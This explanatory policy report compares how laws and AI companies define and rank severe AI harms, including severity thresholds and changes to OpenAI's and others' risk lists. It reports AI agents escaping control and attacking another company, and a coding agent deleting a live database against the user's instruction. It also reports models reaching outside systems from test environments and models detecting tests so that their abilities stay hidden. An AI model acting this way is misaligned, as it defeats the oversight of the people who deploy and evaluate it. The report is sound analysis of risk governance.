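# How governments and AI companies rank severe AI harms, and how the ranking has changed

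## What counts as a severe AI harm, and who sets the priorities

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause many kinds of harm, from an unfair hiring decision to help with a biological weapon. Governments and AI companies cannot give them all the same attention, so they rank them. Some harms get their own laws, specialist testers and rules that can hold back a product, while others are only mentioned in policy documents. A severe AI harm here means one that a law, government institute or company puts in its top tier. The top tiers differ: OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, measures severity by deaths and financial losses, while a criminal law may treat a single sexual image of a child as severe enough.

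This ranking mostly concerns general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks, such as writing, coding, answering questions and making images. It especially concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The ranking took roughly its present form in late 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and the first companies published policies on dangerous capabilities.

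### The harms

Eight kinds of harm come up again and again in laws and company policies, though seldom all in the same one.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms are grouped as CBRN. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public document on how it meets new AI laws, includes both attacks and accidents in this category, especially where a model makes such harm easier to cause for people who lack expertise. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

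A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, damage or disable computer systems. Companies worry most about large attacks on critical systems such as power or finance. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same skill can help defenders repair software or intruders break into it.

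Loss of control is harm from a system that its developer or user can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Harmful manipulation is the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a fake video on social media falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, includes the case in its survey of AI risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

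Extremist content promotes, recruits for or helps plan ideologically motivated violence. For example, a chatbot could write a recruitment post for an armed group and translate it into ten languages. Sexual abuse images include sexual images of children and images made by "nudification", which means creating a fake nude or sexual image of a real person without their consent. Schools have reported pupils using nudification apps on classmates, mostly girls.

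Fraud is deception for gain. Since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which criminals use AI to imitate senior officials' voices and gain access to accounts, information or money. Discrimination is unequal treatment of people by an AI system, often by race or gender. A recruitment tool that marks down women's applications because of what it learned from a firm's past decisions would discriminate without anyone intending it.

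### Misuse, loss of control and ordinary use

The same AI system can cause harm in different ways. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 descriptions of risk from 65 earlier classifications and coded each one by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm and whether the harm is deliberate. People were the cause in 39% of the descriptions and AI systems in 41%. The harm was deliberate in 34% and not deliberate in 35%. These percentages show what researchers have written about and don't measure how often each kind of harm happens.

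Misuse is harm by a person with a bad purpose, as with the official's cloned voice, and it can happen even when the AI system is working perfectly. Loss of control is harm from what the system does on its own, even if nobody has a bad purpose. Harm from ordinary use builds up across many decisions as people use a product the way its maker intended, as with the recruitment tool.

Bengio and colleagues draw similar lines between malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", by which they mean the effects of wide adoption on work and personal autonomy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, for the large-scale risks that the most capable general-purpose models pose. Bengio and colleagues also define loss of control more strictly than OpenAI does. They require that nobody has a clear path to regaining control, so a lapse that engineers can end would not count.

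Real cases often fall between categories. In July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. This resembles loss of control because the user could not direct the system, yet most people would call it a faulty product. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described three incidents in which badly configured test environments let its models reach and affect outside systems, so both human error and the models' actions contributed. Manipulation can be a propagandist's goal, or it can occur when a developer tunes a companion app to keep users talking and the app fosters dependence.

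How a harm comes about determines which remedies can work. A company can limit misuse by screening users and blocking requests, but these steps don't help when the model itself is the problem. That requires tests before release and a reliable way to shut the system down. Addressing discrimination requires comparing results across groups of people over time.

### Five devices and what each can compel

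Governments and companies rank harms through binding laws, the remits of government institutes, voluntary accords, company safety frameworks, and usage policies, along with their enforcement.

Binding laws have the widest reach. Legislators can ban a practice, fine a company or require it to disclose what it does. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and sets different duties for each level. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a yearly framework on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, according to AESOP Academy (2026). Even a duty to publish can change which harms a company lists. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, but harmful manipulation was one of the four harms in the document it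 wrote for California and the EU a year later.

A government institute's remit determines what its scientists work on. The main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A minister can direct such an institute to work on biological weapons or fraud, and its staff must follow. The remit does not by itself give the institute access to a company, which can decline to sign an agreement. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the American institute's parent agency, NIST, announced signed agreements to work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

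Voluntary accords can influence companies even though they bind nobody. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi on secure and trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments, according to the Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The White House Accord of September 2026, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, is also voluntary, though it covers company audits and board oversight. More than a dozen developers published safety frameworks after signing commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before the summit.

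Those frameworks are the fourth device. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry association of the leading developers, gives the logic as "if-then". If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, for instance the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, then the company owes extra safeguards. It must then judge whether those safeguards make the model safe enough to release or train further. The association reserves this treatment for risks with four features:

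- the model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already offer;
- the harm could be severe and large in scale;
- a credible path leads from the model to that harm;
- the harm could arrive suddenly or be impossible to reverse.

A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the company can rewrite it. This is a weakness, but the safeguards of 2025 are evidence that frameworks can impose burdens on the companies that write them.

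A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product, and the company enforces it by blocking requests, closing accounts or reporting users to the police. It is the only one of the five that routinely affects individual fraudsters. The company can enforce it only where it can see what users do. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run the model privately, and the developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it.

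### Why stated and working priorities differ

A harm can rank first on a list and still get little money, testing or enforcement, partly because these resources are scarce. The World Internet Conference recommends that governments set priorities by urgency and potential consequences, which can favour different harms. It judges that crime, false information and failures in critical systems are the most urgent today. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum have settled on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. The two lists are compatible because the first is mostly about harm already happening and the second is mostly about harm that could not be undone.

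Priorities also depend on how easily a harm can be tested. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN, cyberattacks and loss of control, but describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before it. This is reasonable, since a propaganda campaign depends on distribution as much as on the text, but it leaves manipulation without any level at which the company must act. Within CBRN, OpenAI gives nuclear threats less weight and builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones, because it holds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

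Counts of AI harm are of limited help in ranking harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tracks AI incidents and hazards in the news. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Because these are media reports, the rise may reflect more coverage as well as more harm. Fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and a harm that the news doesn't cover can get lower priority for that reason alone.

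Secrecy and competing aims also make it harder to tell how governments rank harms. In August 2026 the US government was keeping its rulebook for frontier models private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), so outsiders could not check which harms it put first. An executive order of June 2026 was meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI innovation, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Such a list doesn't show which aim takes priority when two conflict. Many countries also have limited capacity. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were better equipped with institutions than with technical evaluation or means of checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for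 reporting incidents.

### Three questions to ask of a claimed priority

Naming a harm is one sign that it is a priority, since a general promise of "safe AI" commits its author to nothing specific. But a harm may be missing from a list because another body covers it. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy and copyright in the 2025 edition of their report but left them out in 2026, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader scope.

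One sign of a harm's priority is whether it has money or testing attached. OpenAI's document names both manipulation and biological weapons, but only biological weapons have a developed set of tests. Tests are also less reliable than they used to be because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

The documents that set priorities differ in whether anything happens when someone exceeds a limit. OpenAI undertakes not to release a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk. The New Delhi declaration sets no such limit. Blocked requests and closed accounts show whether a usage policy is enforced, and penalties that an authority has actually imposed show whether a law is.

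### Main changes, 2023 to December 2026

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first company safety framework; OpenAI follows in December.
- October 2023: President Biden signs a broad executive order on AI.
- November 2023: The Bletchley Park summit produces a declaration with 28 signatories, by MeriTalk's count.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
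- August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- February 2025: The UK's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- April 2025: OpenAI stops treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
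- February 2026: 86 countries endorse the New Delhi declaration.
- May 2026: OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework*.
- June 2026: President Trump signs an executive order on AI innovation and cybersecurity.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- September 2026: China issues version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord.
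- November 2026: The World Internet Conference ranks crime, false information and critical-system failures as the most pressing AI risks.

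## How severity is defined, and which harms the definitions leave out

Most definitions of severe AI harm set two thresholds, one for people killed or injured and one for money lost. A risk qualifies if the harm could pass either one. The European Union's AI Act is the exception because its definition has no numerical thresholds.

### The definitions side by side

California set the American pattern in September 2025 with SB 53, whose full text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, but complained that the act lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*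 (2026). The final wording, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI uses two thresholds for severe harm. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses California's figures. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety framework, now in its second version, sets a far higher threshold. The EU's definition is in *Article 3* of the AI Act, which defines the act's terms.

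| Document | Term | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | Yes |
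| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | No number | No |

The third row is slightly narrower than the law it is based on. An accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's threshold but not the figure OpenAI published. This probably matters little, because OpenAI gives the figure as one example of what its definition includes, and the law applies regardless.

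OpenAI's own policy sets a much higher threshold than California's law. The policy refers to "thousands" of victims or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 victims and at least $200 billion, the policy requires about 40 times as many victims as the law, or 200 times as much damage. The British government's National Risk Register falls in between. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it classes an event as catastrophic above 1,000 deaths or at tens of billions of pounds of damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. People who agree that AI poses a "catastrophic" risk may therefore mean anything from 51 casualties to millions.

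In the AI Act, EU legislators instead defined systemic risk with a description. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets a much lower bar for a "serious incident", an event that has already happened, and a single death meets it.

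### How the harm has to happen

Size alone does not make a risk catastrophic in California or New York. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways, which the two laws describe in almost identical words:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
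- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Both states also exclude harm from information that people could find in similar form elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

The second route leaves a large gap. If a hacker directs an AI model step by step through an attack that does $2 billion of damage, a human is overseeing the model, so the attack falls outside the definition unless the model also evades someone's control. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers that case. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which gives the code's text, names large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk and includes cases where models make such attacks easier for malicious people.

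### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI commits to tracking a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It applies these criteria to a whole area, such as biology, so one sufficiently bad scenario can lead it to track the entire area.

A risk is plausible if someone can trace a chain of causes from the model to the severe harm. This test excludes fears with no mechanism behind them, such as a general worry that AI will "destabilise society", but not unlikely events. The Frontier Model Forum, whose four criteria for inclusion overlap heavily with OpenAI's, says an unlikely risk can still be credible, though it concedes that developers have limited evidence for judging such chains of causes.

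A risk is measurable if testers can build an evaluation that closely follows the potential for harm. OpenAI finds influence operations and nuclear weapons hard to test, so they tend to fail this criterion. The company moved nuclear capabilities to a lower "research" category, although a nuclear weapon could kill thousands. Measurability is the hardest criterion to defend as a guide to importance, because a harm without a test can be just as severe. It makes more sense as a guide to what a testing programme can handle. The Forum's list has no equivalent criterion.

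The severity criterion probably excludes the most harms, because it requires thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most individual crimes fall below that threshold, and so does harassment, however common. OpenAI cited this definition when it dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, and added that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI counts a harm as net new only if the same kind of person could not have caused it, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. This excludes cases where a model is just another convenient tool. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that if each developer compares its model with the latest rival, total risk can climb without anyone noticing. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this in principle, but the company reserves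 the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor.

The last criterion requires that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. This excludes slow harms that society can correct as they develop, such as a biased recruitment tool, but includes slow harms that cannot feasibly be repaired. Chin, for instance, counts gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk alongside the sudden kind. The EU's Code is looser. Speed, irreversibility and "reach" (the danger grows with the number of users) all count towards a systemic risk, but none is essential.

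### A billion-dollar scam and three other cases

Suppose a scam costs 200,001 people $5,000 each. The total loss is just enough to exceed the $1 billion threshold in California and New York.

Another obstacle is that neither law defines "incident". If each theft is its own incident, the scam consists of 200,001 incidents of $5,000, each far below the threshold. If the whole campaign is one incident, it meets the threshold. The wording gives some support to the second reading, because both laws refer to a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can include many acts. But the word "single" would mean very little if any number of separate losses could be combined.

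A gang that uses a chatbot to write its scam messages falls outside both definitions, because theft qualifies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent that found the victims, talked to them and took the money on its own could qualify, since legislators listed "theft by false pretense". But frauds of this sort usually consist of many modest losses, so the single-incident condition may exclude the typical form of a crime that the legislators chose to include.

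New York's original act, the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property", but the losses did not have to come from a single incident. Unlike the amended version, it would have covered an autonomous scam once there were 200,000 victims. Its casualty threshold was higher, at 100 people, as it was in an earlier draft of California's bill that a California State Assembly committee analysed. New York's amendments therefore made it easier for deaths and injuries to count, but harder for scattered financial losses.

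The $1 billion scam falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, which is at least 200 times as large. It is more likely to qualify under the EU's Code, whose definition of harmful manipulation includes distorting the behaviour of large populations through deception or personalised targeting. That fairly describes an automated scam, though the Code does not name fraud.

A biological attack passes easily. Imagine that a model gives a novice expert-level help with a known pathogen, and its release kills 3,000 people. For California and New York this is one incident, well over 50 deaths, by the first route on their list. It also meets OpenAI's criteria:

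- Plausible and measurable: OpenAI divides the making of a biological threat into five stages, from the idea to the release, and its tests cover all of them.
- Severe: the deaths run into the thousands.
- Net new: the novice could not have done it with the tools of 2021.
- Irremediable: nobody can reverse the deaths.

If the attack had killed only 60 people, it would still meet California's threshold for severe harm, and OpenAI would still track biological risks because a worse attack would remain plausible.

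If an extremist used a chatbot to choose a target and plan a shooting that killed 60 people, the attack would pass California's casualty threshold in a single incident. It still would not qualify under the state's definition, whatever the death toll, because a human carried it out, the weapon was a gun, and the model did not evade anyone's control. OpenAI's criteria would also exclude it, because 60 deaths is far below their threshold of thousands and gunmen planned such attacks long before chatbots existed.

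A nudification app that makes a million fake images meets neither numerical threshold, because nobody dies and no property is lost. A lawyer could argue that severe psychological harm is a "serious injury", a term neither state defines, but the app would still not fit any of the three routes. Under OpenAI's criteria, it might count as net new if it let people make such images at a scale or cost that older tools did not allow, but it would not meet the severity criterion. When companies that sign the EU's Code list possible risks, they must draw on examples that include non-consensual intimate images and radicalising content. Neither is among the four risks the Code specifies for every signatory: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

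### Rare disasters and common harms

Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the severity of its consequences:

expected harm = probability × severity

The AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year, the same as if a faulty medical chatbot contributed to ten deaths every year. Only the attack could meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths from a single incident, because the deaths involving the chatbot happen one at a time, however many years they continue.

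There are good reasons to treat the two differently. An attack on that scale could overwhelm hospitals, while the chatbot's errors leave evidence that investigators can learn from before the next one occurs. The Frontier Model Forum argues that extreme risks typically lack adequate warning signs, which leaves developers little time to react. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude. These points justify giving the attack extra weight, but not ignoring the chatbot's victims, as a threshold does if nobody else is looking after them.

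The comparison also depends on a probability that nobody knows well. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, its expected toll falls to one death a year and the chatbot is ten times worse. If the chance is 1 in 100, the attack is ten times worse. The AI definitions set no numerical limits on likelihood, but older industries have more data and can limit likelihood as well as severity. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

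### Do the thresholds hide widespread harm?

A threshold that applies to each incident can miss any amount of harm spread across many small incidents. Critics can point to the scam and the nudification app, and also to discrimination, which violates people's rights without necessarily causing deaths or property damage. Ziosi and colleagues find that criteria based on a model's capabilities are poorly suited to such risks, because testing what the model can do does not reveal them. California's definition of "catastrophic risk" may also be slow to change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "catastrophic risk".

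The usual reply is that other law already covers these harms. Fraud, murder and discrimination were illegal before frontier models existed, so rules for frontier developers should add only what is missing. The EU Code's drafters took this view. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to face its duties, wanted those duties limited to risks specific to the most advanced models, and treated other EU laws as a complement. OpenAI likewise maintains that its wider safety work deals with harms below its severity threshold. The Institute for Law & AI gives another reason for special rules on the most severe risks. It argues that legal liability has limited value against many of them because of how insurers price them. If the threat of lawsuits cannot be relied on to prevent a disaster, the state needs another way to do so.

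The reply is convincing about the shooting, where the police and courts have clear powers over the gunman. It is weaker for harms that are both widespread and new. A law against fraud does little for a victim who cannot find the fraudster, and an autonomous scam might not have a human fraudster. Frontier models could add this kind of harm, so by the defenders' own reasoning the frontier rules should cover it, but the single-incident condition may exclude it.

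### How measurable the thresholds are

The thresholds apply mainly before a model is released, when there are no deaths or damage to count. They refer to a "foreseeable and material risk", but neither state specified how likely a harm must be for the risk to count as "material". Developers therefore test what a model can do and use the results as a stand-in for risk. For example, OpenAI's main biological threshold is whether a model gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021.

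Turning that into expected deaths takes three estimates: how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model raises their chance of success, and how many people a successful attack would kill. As an invented example, if 100 people a year attempted an attack, the model raised their chance of success by one percentage point, and each success killed 1,000 people, the model would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. If only one person a year made an attempt, it would add 10. The model's test result would be the same in both cases, because testing mainly informs the second estimate.

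Even that estimate is uncertain. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the results, and testers may give a model weaker tools than its eventual users will have. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on ability. It also counts some models as over a threshold when tests cannot rule this out, so a model classed as over the threshold has not always been proven dangerous.

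Some researchers are trying to calculate risk directly. One method that Ziosi and colleagues describe breaks an attack into steps, estimates how each step would go without AI, uses benchmark scores to judge how much AI changes each one, and then combines the results. Its developers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Estimates for rare and very severe events rely on expert judgement because there is little history to check them against.

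The EU's definition is even harder to measure. Karathanasis argues in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* that "high-impact" and "significant impact" are unclear terms that could cause confusion about a risk's source and extent. The meaning of "high-impact" also changes over time, because it depends on what the most advanced models can do.

The rules cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them, which is the easiest figure to check. California and New York set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25, a tenth of that. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, and the chairs who drafted the EU's Code warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the EU threshold within a few years.

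## How AI companies choose which dangerous capabilities to track

A company can use a severity threshold to say which disasters matter most, but it must also work out which abilities in a new model could lead to one and how to spot them before release. Companies do this in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that twelve of the companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit had published one and six had not.

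### From threat model to release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes each step. For biological weapons, the company starts with a threat model, which sets out who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what an AI model would add. Its main worry is a person with basic technical training who uses a model to make a known biological agent without a government's help. It also considers an expert who uses a model to develop a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones. OpenAI thinks such an agent could kill millions.

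OpenAI derives a tracked capability from the threat model, in this case a model's ability to speed up biological research and pass on expert laboratory knowledge. The company tracks this capability because it meets the five criteria described in the previous section. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, approves the threat models.

Each capability OpenAI tracks has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented one. The thresholds describe what a model can do and are not test scores. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant who is a very good mid-career engineer by 2024 standards. It reaches Critical when it can do AI research entirely on its own, or when developing a new generation of models takes a fifth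 as long as it did in 2024 and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every new frontier model. Each test has a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and they give it the best tools available. The Safety Advisory Group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an examination by outside experts, before it judges the evidence as a whole.

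If the model has reached a threshold, OpenAI must show that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, or giving access only to people it trusts. It can guard against a model that might cause harm on its own by restricting the systems the model can reach, or by collecting evidence that the model follows instructions, even vague ones. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach.

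The advisory group then recommends whether to release the model, and leadership decides. Leadership can also decide without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development. For Critical models, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

In 2025 OpenAI had not specified them, as the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. The omission became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it explained that it needed a broader approach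 than the current framework and would revise the framework. By November a model had to pass one safety review before it could move from sealed research environments to use by staff, and another before it reached the public, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### How OpenAI's list changed

OpenAI has published three lists since 2023. The third is in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework divides most risks into three tiers of increasing capability.

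| Area | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked | Research only | Named, but absent from the tiers |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Not in the framework | Named, no tiers |
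| Autonomy | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked, the rest research only | Three tiers for loss of control, mostly exploratory |

"Research only" means that OpenAI studies a threat and tries to develop tests for it but does not yet treat it as a tracked capability. In 2025 the company split autonomy into several parts. It kept self-improvement on the main list because a sudden acceleration in AI research could be hard to notice and impossible to undo, and because it had separate tests for self-improvement. It judged that its threat models were too immature for the other parts, which included a model's ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources without help.

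OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also joined the steering committee of C2PA, which works on ways to show where digital content came from.

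These measures have some force, since OpenAI can close a propagandist's account, but none of them includes a test that could delay a model's release. The Model Spec is also partly aspirational. When OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, the company admitted that its current models did not yet fully reflect the spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

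OpenAI listed manipulation again in May 2026 because the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess it. Manipulation is on the company's list for regulators but not in its own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The list for regulators has no tiers for manipulation, so no test result could show that a model had become too persuasive to release.

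### Was dropping persuasion justified?

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion mainly because it judged that the risk fell below its severity threshold. It also argued that many of the remedies have to come from society, and in 2026 it added that monitoring models after release works better than testing them beforehand.

Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to these reasons. In June, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems had out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In November, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight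 weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which it argued openly.

The November result supports OpenAI's judgment on severity. On this evidence, a company or government that secretly biased a popular chatbot would change few minds, at least on one policy over two months. A one-point shift could matter in a very close election, but that harm would be far less severe than thousands of deaths.

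It is less reassuring about influence operations, which OpenAI names in its definition of harmful manipulation. The people who run them usually hide the speaker's identity rather than the speaker's views. Someone using a fake account to pose as a worried neighbour can still argue openly, which is closer to the 21-point conversation than to the 1-point one. The hard part would be getting strangers to stay in the conversation, as volunteers in an experiment do.

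OpenAI's severity criterion also requires only a plausible route to severe harm. For example, a campaign that talked enough people out of a vaccine during a pandemic could kill thousands. The better argument for leaving persuasion out may be that human propagandists could already run such a campaign, so the harm would not be new. The June result weakens that argument, because a machine that outperforms debate champions and can hold any number of conversations at once could do what human propagandists cannot.

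The claim that testing before release suits this risk poorly now looks doubtful too. A company could turn both teams' measures of persuasion into a threshold, for example by comparing each new model with trained human persuaders. Such a test would miss how a message spreads, so OpenAI would still need monitoring, which it could do alongside testing. Dropping persuasion in 2025 was consistent with OpenAI's own criteria, but leaving it without any tiers a year later is harder to defend.

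### Why nuclear weapons rank below biological ones

A nuclear weapon could easily meet OpenAI's severity criterion, but the company ranks the risk lower because it thinks a chatbot could add little. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder would also need knowledge of ballistics, specialised equipment and fissile material, which a model can't supply. Advice can help at more points in biological work, and OpenAI's biological tests include problems such as fixing a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong.

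OpenAI tests biological capabilities before chemical ones because biological attacks could be more severe, and it puts nuclear research ahead of radiological research for the same reason.

The argument is strongest for a lone attacker or a small group. A government with its own fissile material might lack only expertise, which a model could help provide. OpenAI partly allows for this, since its research category includes models that would significantly speed up an undetected nuclear programme. If a model reached that point, the company would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government. For now, it trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and tests whether they do.

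### The other companies' lists

Anthropic has revised its list several times. Version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, pairs capability thresholds with recommendations for what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic wrote that it wanted the policy to cover the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it would meet other legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI also separates its own priorities from what it writes for regulators.

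The thresholds have continued to change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records updates to two, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company warned in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply faster AI-driven progress. It had not found that any current model had crossed the threshold, and was considering another revision of the policy.

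Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation in the third version of its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only one of 12 companies to cover all four of these areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; manipulation; and automated AI research. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the company has since added provisions on loss of control.

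The table shows the main risks on each company's list and the year of the version described. Some of the 2025 lists may have changed since.

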